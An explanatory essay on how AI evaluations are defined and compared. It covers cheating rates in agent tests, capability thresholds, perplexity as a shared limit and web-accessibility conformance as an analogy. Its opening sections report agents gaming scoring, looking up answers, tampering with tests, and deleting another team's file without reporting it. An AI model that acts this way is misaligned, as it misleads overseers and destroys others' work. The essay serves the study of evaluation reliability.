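The rates depend on what Gray Swan counts as cheating. According to Faisal, an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

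Many people would call that careless or destructive, but it didn't exploit a scoring system. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same results, describes the test as measuring how often a model exploits flaws in the scoring rules without really completing the task. A reader using that definition would misunderstand what the 62.8% includes.

Other researchers count cheating differently. AISI looks for attempts to reach a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. An AI monitor reads the record of each run, and AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives AISI's rates for two models. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark, and counted how many successes involved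 cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) counted only cheating to pass an automated check.

| Source | What counts as cheating | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Tampering with the scoring, undermining the goal, or crossing a boundary | Runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |
| AISI | Attempting a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules | Runs on hacking tests | 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview |
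| Kouremetis and colleagues | Succeeding illegitimately, for example by finding a published solution | Successful runs | 37.1% across 22 models |
| Vaid | Cheating to pass an automated check | Agents in the first round, told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted | 33% |

The third column matters as much as the second. In a summary of the Cybench study, Kouremetis (2026) reports that models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The difference of 15.4 percentage points can be reported as 37% of successes involving cheating, or as 15% of all runs ending in a success that involved cheating. Two earlier audits of Cybench had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs, figures that also cannot be compared directly with each other.

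Instructions also change the cheating rate. When the Cybench researchers listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate across all models fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though a few models cheated more. A table of cheating rates should therefore include the instructions, or at least describe them.

A definition of cheating can also change a capability score. METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete 11-hour tasks half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. R&D World reports that discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* says that METR's standard method is to treat cheating as failure. That rule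 makes the result easier to compare with METR's earlier ones, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

Labels make a similar difference outside the laboratory. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents reported by users, which an AI model sorted into overlapping categories. Only 217, or 6.0%, are labelled "reward hacking", the usual technical term for gaming a test. Including the separate labels "metric spoofing" and "test tampering" would raise the share to up to 9.7%.

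A version of the RFC 6576 procedure could show whether a definition of cheating is clear. Two teams would label the same 200 runs separately, using only the written definition. Suppose one team flags 12 runs, the other flags 14, and 8 runs are flagged by both. The teams agree on 190 of the 200 runs, or 95%, largely because most runs are plainly honest. Of the 18 runs that either team flagged, they agree on only 8, so the definition needs work.

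### A score of 61 or 48

In a hypothetical example, Laboratory A gives a model 100 tasks and records 61 successes, and Laboratory B gives the same model 100 tasks and records 48. Could chance explain the gap?

Suppose first that each laboratory drew its tasks at random from the same large pool. Together they recorded 109 successes in 200 tries, or 54.5%. If both were really measuring the same success rate, the standard error of the difference between them, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, would be

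√(0.545 × 0.455 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.070,

or 7 percentage points. The gap of 13 points is about 1.85 times that. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6.5% of the time, or once in every fifteen comparisons. By the usual 5% standard, the laboratories cannot rule out chance. They have not shown that they agree either, since the data are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about zero to 27 points.

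If both laboratories used the same 100 tasks, they can learn more by comparing the results task by task. Suppose the model solved 44 tasks in both laboratories, 17 only in A and 4 only in B. If the results differed only by chance, each of those 21 disagreements would be equally likely to favour A or B, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 4 would occur only about 0.7% of the time, so the difference probably has another cause. If the model instead solved 31 tasks in both, 30 only in A and 17 only in B, the totals would still be 61 and 48, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Laboratories should therefore publish results for each task, even if they have to identify the tasks by number without showing their contents.

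Several differences in protocol could produce the gap:

- **Attempts:** A may allow three attempts at each task, and B only one.
- **Time and computing:** B may stop the model after an hour, when some tasks need two.
- **Tools:** A may provide internet access or better software for running code.
- **Instructions:** A may tell the model to check its work before submitting it.
- **Scoring:** A may give credit for a partly correct answer, or count cheating as success. If 13 of A's 61 successes involved cheating, that alone would explain the gap. It would be 21% of the successes, well below the 37.1% in the Cybench study.
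- **The model:** A and B may have used different settings, or different hosts.
- **Broken tasks:** A missing file in B's copy could make some tasks impossible.

Following RFC 6576, each laboratory would first repeat its own test. Suppose A's scores vary by up to 4 points between repetitions, B's vary by less, and the laboratories had agreed beforehand to allow 3 points for known differences. They would accept a gap of up to 7 points between their scores, but not one of 13. To find the cause of the larger gap, they would change one thing at a time. If B's score rises to 59 when it adopts A's time limit, the time limit explains most of the gap, and the protocol should have specified it. Choosing the score that should trigger action is a separate decision, but a threshold of 55 would be meaningless until the laboratories had settled the time limit.

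A single protocol also has a drawback, because everyone who uses it will miss the same problems. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's view that designing such tests involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", too many for one team to explore. Evaluators can use a shared protocol to compare models and still invent their own tests to look for new problems.

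### Would publishing a test spoil it?

Developers train models on internet text, so a published test may end up in the training data, and the model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. AISI and Kouremetis et al. have also caught models looking up answers during a test. Publishing a test about biological weapons could itself be dangerous.

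But when a test is private, outsiders cannot tell whether it is fair or contains mistakes. They also have to trust the tester, and Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers. Faisal reports, however, that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. If the tester runs a private test through a developer's own service, the developer could also read the questions. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but the tester may have no way to check whether the developer complies.

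Much of this conflict disappears if the tester publishes the protocol and keeps the tasks secret. The protocol would include the definitions, the scoring rules, the limits on time and attempts, and the instructions for writing tasks, with a few examples. School examiners do something similar when they publish the syllabus and past papers but not the questions for the next exam. The tester could retire some tasks each year and publish them so that outsiders could check them for errors. Before testing, it could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret tasks, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them later.

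A second laboratory would then write its own tasks from the recipe and keep them secret too. Both would test the same five or six models under the same conditions. Scores that agreed within a margin set in advance would be good evidence that the recipe was clear, and neither laboratory would have had to show the other its questions. If the scores disagreed, a few people from each laboratory could examine both sets of tasks in confidence and decide which sentence of the recipe to rewrite. This would cost roughly twice as much as a single test, and it would not show whether models behave differently when they detect a test. It also would not work for a recipe that is itself dangerous, as one for biological weapons might be. In that case, two government institutes with cleared staff could do the same work and publish only the scores and the size of the disagreement.

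## Dangerous capability thresholds

Two laboratories may agree that a model scored 61 on a biology test and still disagree about whether it is dangerous, because someone has to choose the score at which the company must act. That choice is one of six parts of a capability threshold:

1. The ability: what the model can do, or help someone do.
2. The baseline: what testers compare the model with.
3. The test: the full evaluation protocol.
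4. The cut-off: the result that counts as crossing the threshold.
5. The judge: whoever decides that a model has crossed it.
6. The consequence: what the company must then do.

People can agree on most of these and still dispute one. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, OpenAI and the Midas Project agreed that the model was in the "High" category and disagreed only about the consequence.

### Biological weapons in five texts

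Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for help with biological weapons, and SB 53 and the EU's code of practice cover the same danger. The table compares how the three companies word the first level that calls for stronger safeguards, using Anthropic's text from October 2024, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| Text | Who gets the help | Compared with what | How much help counts | For what |
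|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Not stated | Enough to "significantly help" | Making or obtaining, and using, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" help that enables them to succeed | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
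| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Not stated | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | An attack with one of the same four kinds of weapon |
| SB 53 | Anyone | Information available in similar form from a source other than an AI model | "Expert-level assistance" | A single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage |
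| EU code | Malicious actors, or someone who causes an accident | Not stated | "Significantly" lower barriers or greater impact | Attacks or accidents with any of the four |

Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to its list of policy changes, Anthropic revised that threshold in May 2026 to better match the danger it had in mind.

Testers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model crosses a threshold, because they use different baselines. Suppose they give groups of biology students a harmless planning exercise as a stand-in for a dangerous one. Students with the tools of 2021 succeed 20% of the time, and students with today's internet but no chatbot succeed 25% of the time. Last year's model raises that to 36%, and the new model raises it to 40%. The success rate with the new model is twice the rate with the tools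 of 2021, which are OpenAI's baseline. It is 1.6 times the rate with today's internet, which is close to the comparison in SB 53, and only about 1.1 times the rate with last year's model.

A company that always used its previous model as the baseline could report small increases indefinitely. Ten releases that each raised the success rate by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6. OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 prevents this, although the comparison will seem odder as people forget how they worked without chatbots.

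The texts also differ in how they add up harm and whether they cover accidents. Ten attacks that each killed 20 people would fall outside SB 53's definition, because no single incident reaches 50. They might well meet Google DeepMind's, since expected harm can combine many small attacks, though "at severe scale" could refer to the size of each attack. The EU code covers a careless researcher who accidentally releases a pathogen with a model's help, while the companies' thresholds mostly concern people who want a weapon.

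None of the three companies includes a test or a score in the threshold itself. This is sensible, since a score of 55 on a fixed test would mean little once every model scored 90. But it leaves words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" as the cut-off. The companies also judge their own models. At OpenAI, for example, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides.

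An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a second cut-off below the first. The company could release a model with ordinary safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A safety margin is a good idea, but the policy left this second cut-off undefined, like the first.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

AI companies increasingly use AI to do AI research. If this makes progress much faster, AI systems may gain new abilities before anyone has built safeguards for them, and people may lose track of what the systems are doing. Anthropic's policy has included a threshold for this danger since 2024, and the company has rewritten that threshold several times.

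In the October 2024 version, a model crossed the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means growth in the computing power used to train the best models, adjusted for better training methods.

In March 2025 Anthropic made these into separate thresholds and put a number on the acceleration. Meeting that threshold required observing or projecting that the world's most capable model would gain as much effective computing power in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average gain at about 35-fold a year, so the cut-off was roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35) in one year.

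In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced effective computing power with a doubling of the 2018–2024 rate of "AI progress". Since the April clarification, "AI progress" has meant progress in AI's capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The threshold applies if the doubling is observed or expected.

By then Anthropic was struggling to judge whether its models had crossed the older threshold, for automating a junior researcher's work. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but acknowledged that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which was much of what the threshold would have required. When a threshold's requirements are easy enough to meet, a company can meet them early and postpone the argument over whether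 it has to.

### Does more code mean faster progress?

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger from automated research was low, partly based on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and people have trouble judging how much AI speeds them up. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

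Outsiders had trouble knowing what Anthropic's figures measured. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the safety research group Redwood Research asked for the exact survey question, how long people had spent answering it, and a precise statement of what senior staff believed. A fourfold gain in productivity could mean that a task takes a quarter of the time, or that a team produces four times as much value. The first doesn't lead to the second if people spend the time they save on work that hardly matters.

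Code is easier to count. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff were producing eight times as much code per person as before AI coding tools. A July note by METR (2026) used this figure to estimate the gain in a researcher's total output. Cobb–Douglas, a standard economic formula, raises the gain in each kind of work to the power of that work's share of the day. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times the code gives 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8 times the total output. Other standard formulas also gave more than a doubling. The note assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

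Kwa, the METR researcher who wrote the note, drew this conclusion, and some colleagues disagree. One reader objected that researchers might use the extra code to test more ideas without finding good ones more often, in which case output would hardly rise however much code they wrote.

Even a firm figure of 2.8 would not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers' output and computing power, and computing power stays the same. Under the same kind of formula, progress would speed up by the square root of 2.8, about 1.7 times. Doubling the pace of progress would take a fourfold gain in output. Many readers of the February policy would have thought a company at 2.8 had crossed the threshold, but under the April clarification it might not have.

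### METR's assessment and Anthropic's announcement

METR then examined the question from inside Anthropic, where its staff worked from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The evaluators would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

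Much of this rests on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but considered this very uncertain.

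Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. It added that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so publishing everything might not have ended the argument.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

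Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on expectations about future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

### The same evidence, different answers

A reader can accept every number in METR's assessment and still conclude either that Anthropic has reached a doubling or that it has not. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best scores on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024 than they had over the previous two years. METR's baseline period starts around then, so progress during it was already fast by older standards.

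| Reading of "doubling the rate" | Estimate | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025, against March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 | Almost |
| All developers' models, over the same periods | 1.4 | No |
| Anthropic's models since October 2025, against the two years before April 2024 | 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.6 | Yes |
| Anthropic's current rate, against its likely rate without AI's help | 1.9 ÷ 1.18 = 1.6 | No |

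The estimate of 3.6 is rough because it multiplies results from two indexes that cover different sets of models. But of the four baselines, its baseline is the closest to the 2018 to 2024 period in Anthropic's policy.

The estimate of 1.6 instead concerns whether AI caused the doubling. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, the rate without it would have been 1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.18. This assumes that AI contributed nothing before October 2025. The total speed may be all that matters to a reader worried that progress is outrunning safeguards, but a reader worried about AI improving itself needs to know how much of that speed comes from AI.

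The confidence interval adds another difficulty because it runs from 1.5, which is below a doubling, to 2.8, which is well above it. Should a company consider the threshold crossed when its best estimate is 1.9, or only when it is confident that the true figure exceeds 2? Anthropic's policy would be safer if uncertainty counted as crossing, but then a poor measurement could trigger it as easily as a dangerous model.

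Twice as many index points a year may also not mean twice as much progress. An index can show that one model is better than another without showing that a gain from 150 to 160 matters as much as a gain from 120 to 130. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

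People can also disagree about the word "expected." In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extended METR's trend and concluded that AI might be less than a year from fully improving itself, since METR had found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR had no decisive evidence that AI was the cause of the acceleration. Both accounts are consistent with the assessment, but a reader who trusts the trend will expect a doubling soon, while one who doubts the cause has less reason to.

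Two people could even agree on a forecast but disagree about what it means they should expect. Suppose both think there is a 70% chance that next year's rate will be 1.7 times the old one and a 30% chance that it will be 3 times. The average is 0.7 × 1.7 + 0.3 × 3, or 2.09, so they expect the rate to more than double in the statistical sense of "expect", but not in the everyday sense, because they think it will probably be less than twice the old rate.

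A threshold that includes expectations is still useful, because safeguards take time to build and waiting to observe a doubling may leave too little time. Anthropic's announcement used the threshold this way. But Anthropic itself judged whether it had crossed the threshold, mostly on private evidence, and crossing it had far fewer consequences by November than in 2024 because the company had dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund had argued that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting it had crossed a line. The timing of the announcement fits their argument, although Anthropic's models had also become much more capable in the meantime.

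### Perplexity as a shared limit

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that all leading developers share limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in those safeguards grew.

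Developers who share a capability limit also need a shared way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict an enormous amount of text. Developers could therefore track progress by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before and is lower for better models.

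A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Perplexity combines the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

Here N is the number of tokens. If a model gives the four words in "the test is over" probabilities of 1/4, 1/16, 1/2 and 1/2, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty per word equals that of a choice among four equally likely words.

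OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model with a loss of 0.76.

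Perplexity has advantages as a measure. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power alone would miss. Using it doesn't require anyone to decide how much help with a weapon is "meaningful".

### How the text and the tokens change the number

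But two developers can report different perplexities for models that predict equally well. For example, several models might give "the test is over" the same total probability, 1/256, but split its 16 characters into different tokens.

| Tokens | Perplexity | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| 2 long pieces | 16 | 0.5 |
| 4 words | 4 | 0.5 |
| 8 short fragments | 2 | 0.5 |

The model that uses eight fragments appears far better because each fragment is easier to guess. The difference disappears in the last column. A probability of 1/256 is 8 bits of information, since 2<sup>8</sup> is 256, and 8 bits over 16 characters is 0.5 bits per character however the model splits the text. Developers could agree to report bits per character instead.

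This may already matter within one company. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the published graph does not correct for the change.

Counting characters still leaves open which text to use. Suppose a model gives each token of a routine computer log a probability of 1/2 and each token of an unfamiliar poem a probability of 1/16. Its perplexity is 2 on the log and 16 on the poem. On a collection with equal numbers of tokens from each, its perplexity is about 5.7, but if nine tenths of the tokens come from logs, it is about 2.5. A developer could therefore appear nearer to a limit, or further from it, by changing the collection.

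OpenAI tests its models on its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. The models are less likely to have already seen this text, but rivals cannot repeat the measurement. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's figures on 4 December. Anthropic uses different text and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, as Kaplan points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

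### Kaplan's objections and the replies

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can predict how strong a model will be after its initial training. He doubts the value of loss as a limit, mainly because developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for doing tasks well. This stage greatly improves the model's reasoning and coding but does not count towards the loss.

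Loss can fail to reflect large gains in capability, as OpenAI's own models show. Lorica reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 at predicting text, although it came almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's loss, they might still have been free to release much of what followed.

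Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the wait to invent better training methods, then advance rapidly as soon as the limit rose.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had considered most of these objections in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, two days before Kaplan's post. As an extreme example of gaming, they describe a model that can never write the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, yet might be just as capable at nearly everything else. Even one word can make a model look much weaker than it is. If the model in the example above gave "over" a probability of one in a billion instead of 1/2, its perplexity on those four words would rise from 4 to about 600.

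Auditors could catch crude tricks like this by reading the training code and giving the model a little extra training to recover hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues worry more about honest borderline cases. For example, if a company switches from training its models to predict the next token to some other objective, it may be unclear whether the change is gaming or progress.

They still support a limit. It would gain some time even if developers later caught up, and further limits can be added later to an incomplete shared rule. They think a third party could fairly easily build a common set of text for all developers, which would solve the problem of comparison. But they note that Pachocki does not name an adjudicator. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, he also does not suggest where the first limit should be. OpenAI's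 proposal therefore has no cut-off or adjudicator, but it does have a precise test, which the thresholds for biological weapons lack even though they name a danger.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much a limit would slow progress. It compared open-weight reasoning models that had the same perplexity after initial training. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially if companies moved all their effort into later training.

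Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning is therefore the most serious. If developers already do as much of it as they profitably can, a perplexity limit will slow them without changing much else. If they are holding back because better initial training is cheaper, they will respond to the limit by moving money to the stage that Kaplan considers harder to align. Larsen and colleagues accept that a perplexity limit is incomplete, but that doesn't fully answer an objection about the kind of progress the limit would encourage. A limit that also covered capability scores after all training would answer it better, but would bring back the benchmarks that perplexity was meant to replace.

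### What standards techniques could settle

It would help to separate the definition of accelerated research from the test for it, as the IETF did for router speeds. One document could define acceleration as a company's rate of progress with AI divided by its rate without AI. Another could specify how to measure both rates, perhaps by withholding AI tools from randomly chosen projects.

The definition would also need a baseline with dates and a meaning for "expected", such as at least an even chance of a doubling within twelve months. The exact percentage matters less than having one. The table of readings above would then have only one row, though the estimate in that row would still be uncertain.

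Decisions about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold would be more credible if an outside judge made them. METR came close to filling this role at Anthropic, but the company could redact its evidence and made the official decision itself. Under a better arrangement, a small panel would see all the evidence, make the decision, and publish its reasons with as few redactions as possible. The company would also have to answer recorded objections. For example, after METR's reviewers wrote that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain where it disagreed, as an IETF chair must when overriding a serious objection.

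To adopt a shared perplexity limit, developers would need to measure perplexity per character on the same text and have an auditor. Altman has linked the proposal to the White House Accords. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that AI companies agreed under the accords to establish safety standards, so they may have a place to negotiate these details. Competition law is another obstacle to any agreement among rivals to limit development.

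None of these techniques can determine how much risk to accept. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with British government guidance, tentatively suggests setting thresholds as yearly probabilities of serious harm before any safeguards are applied. A company would set the lower level 100 times below the upper one, for example at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000.

Suppose every expert agrees that a model, without safeguards, adds 3 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands, and that it will also speed up the search for new vaccines. The added risk is below a limit of 1 in 10,000 but far above a limit of 1 in a million. Someone with a sick child may prefer the higher limit, and someone who expects no benefit from the model may refuse even the lower one. They disagree about how much risk to accept for the benefits, so a better definition will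 not bring them together.

A working group's chair could record that the group had weighed objections, but most of the people exposed to the danger would not be in the group. Their legislators could set a limit for them, though California's did not do so in SB 53.

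## Alignment claims and conformance claims

Unlike capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, alignment claims concern what it tends to do, or would do if it had the chance. No test shows that directly. The W3C has worked since the 1990s on web accessibility, another quality that people value and disagree about. A web page is accessible if people with disabilities can use it.

### How "accessible" became checkable

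The W3C published its first Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) in 1999. One of them was to use the clearest and simplest language appropriate for a site's content. It was hard to show that an author had broken this rule, because the author of a tax form, for example, could always argue that the subject required complicated language. A List Apart's *Testability Costs Too Much* traces the demand for testable guidelines to 2000, when critics complained that some of the original guidelines were so vague that people ignored them.

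Version 2.0 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, published in 2008, turned each requirement into a success criterion, a statement that is either true or false of a page. A criterion qualified if software could check it, or if the working group believed that at least 80% of knowledgeable people would reach the same verdict. For example, software can check whether ordinary text has a contrast ratio with its background of at least 4.5 to 1, as level AA requires, or 7 to 1, as the strictest level, AAA, requires.

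Other criteria need a person to judge them. WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, asked how anyone would test whether the words a blind reader hears in place of an image give "equivalent information". For a photograph of a mayor in a flooded street, the mayor's name might be enough, or the reader might need to know how deep the water is. WebAIM also considered the 80% figure arbitrary.

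To reach level AA, a page must meet every criterion at levels A and AA, or 55 of the 86 criteria in version 2.2. The W3C advises against requiring level AAA for whole websites, because some content cannot meet all the AAA criteria.

Nobody has to make a conformance claim, but the W3C requires anyone who does to state five things:

1. The date of the claim.
2. The title, version and web address of the guidelines.
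3. The level.
4. The pages covered.
5. The technologies relied on, such as HTML or JavaScript.

A shop might claim that on 1 December 2026 every page on its website met WCAG 2.2 at level AA, relying on HTML, CSS and JavaScript. The shop cannot leave out the payment page, because a process such as buying something conforms only if every step does. Because the claim lists JavaScript, someone whose browser does not run it can tell that the claim may not hold for them.

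A specific claim is also easier to prove false. In January 2025, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had misled customers by advertising that its AI tool could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). A vague promise, such as "a more inclusive web", would have been harder for the Commission to challenge.

Laws usually cite a fixed version of a standard. The American rules for federal agencies refer to WCAG 2.0, and a 2024 rule for state and local governments refers to 2.1. The W3C published version 2.2 in October 2023, but Disability World's *WCAG 2.2 adoption rate* (2026) found that most accessibility laws did not yet cite it. The delay protects website owners from duties that change without notice, but it leaves newer requirements optional. To limit confusion, the W3C designs each 2.x version so that a page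 that meets it also meets the earlier ones.

### Do evaluators agree?

Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2012) tested the 80% assumption in *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?* They had 25 experienced evaluators and 27 students with 14 hours of training check four pages, from Facebook, IMDb, Bloomberg and Scientific American. Each person worked separately and checked the pages against all 61 criteria in WCAG 2.0, marking each one "pass", "fail" or "not applicable".

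On average, 73% of the experienced evaluators gave the most common answer. Only 5 of the 61 criteria reached 80% agreement on all four pages, and 9 did not reach it on any. The other 47 reached it on only some pages, so whether people can agree on a criterion depends partly on the page. The students agreed with each other about as often as the experienced evaluators did.

The experienced evaluators missed 26% to 35% of the true problems, and a similar share of the problems they reported were false. But the researchers had no independent way to know which problems were true, so they used the majority view of these evaluators. If one evaluator noticed a real flaw that the others overlooked, the researchers counted the flaw as a false problem.

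Small error rates matter when a page has to pass every criterion. Suppose a page meets all 55 criteria for level AA, and an evaluator has a 2% chance of wrongly failing each one. If the errors are independent, the page has a 0.98<sup>55</sup>, or about 33%, chance of passing the whole audit.

Other studies broadly support the result, though not all of them are independent. In *Testability and Validity of WCAG 2.0* (2010), the same three researchers had used the same four pages with 22 experts, who reached 80% agreement on about half of the criteria. *Measuring and comparing the reliability of the structured walkthrough evaluation method with novices and experts* describes a later study of a simpler method with 15 checks, in which experts reached 80% agreement on seven. On one check, for a link that lets users skip past the menu, novices agreed with each other more than the experts did, but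 only 1% of their answers were right because they had all misunderstood the question in the same way.

Discussion helps reviewers less than one might expect. In *Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations* (Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues, 2016), 20 novices checked a page alone and then revised their answers in pairs. The pairs found more true problems than individuals did, but still missed 35%. In the 2012 study, the merged lists of two novices who had never spoken missed only 22%. A merged list keeps everything either person reported, including the mistakes, whereas people who talk can persuade each other to drop a real problem. Two reviewers of an AI model should therefore write down their concerns separately before comparing notes.

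AI may make such audits cheaper. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) describes a system that gives an AI agent separate instructions for each criterion and lets it abstain. The researchers tested it on 250 combinations of page and criterion, of which 78 were labelled as problems. They inferred that the other 172 had no problems, which is weaker evidence than checking them and finding none.

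### Pages that conform but do not work

A page can meet the guidelines and still be unusable. In 2012, Christopher Power and colleagues watched 32 blind people carry out tasks on 16 websites. Brajnik and colleagues note that WCAG 2.0 covered only about half of the problems the participants met. A form might have a correct label on every field but present its questions in an order that makes no sense to someone who hears them one at a time.

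The W3C acknowledges in the guidelines that even a page at level AAA will not be accessible to everyone, particularly people with some cognitive and learning disabilities. This is partly because the requirements must be testable. Plain language and a simple layout may help these users most, but people rarely agree on whether a page has them. WebAIM discusses the argument that the W3C therefore left out techniques that would have helped. Developers of alignment tests face the same temptation to measure what evaluators can agree on.

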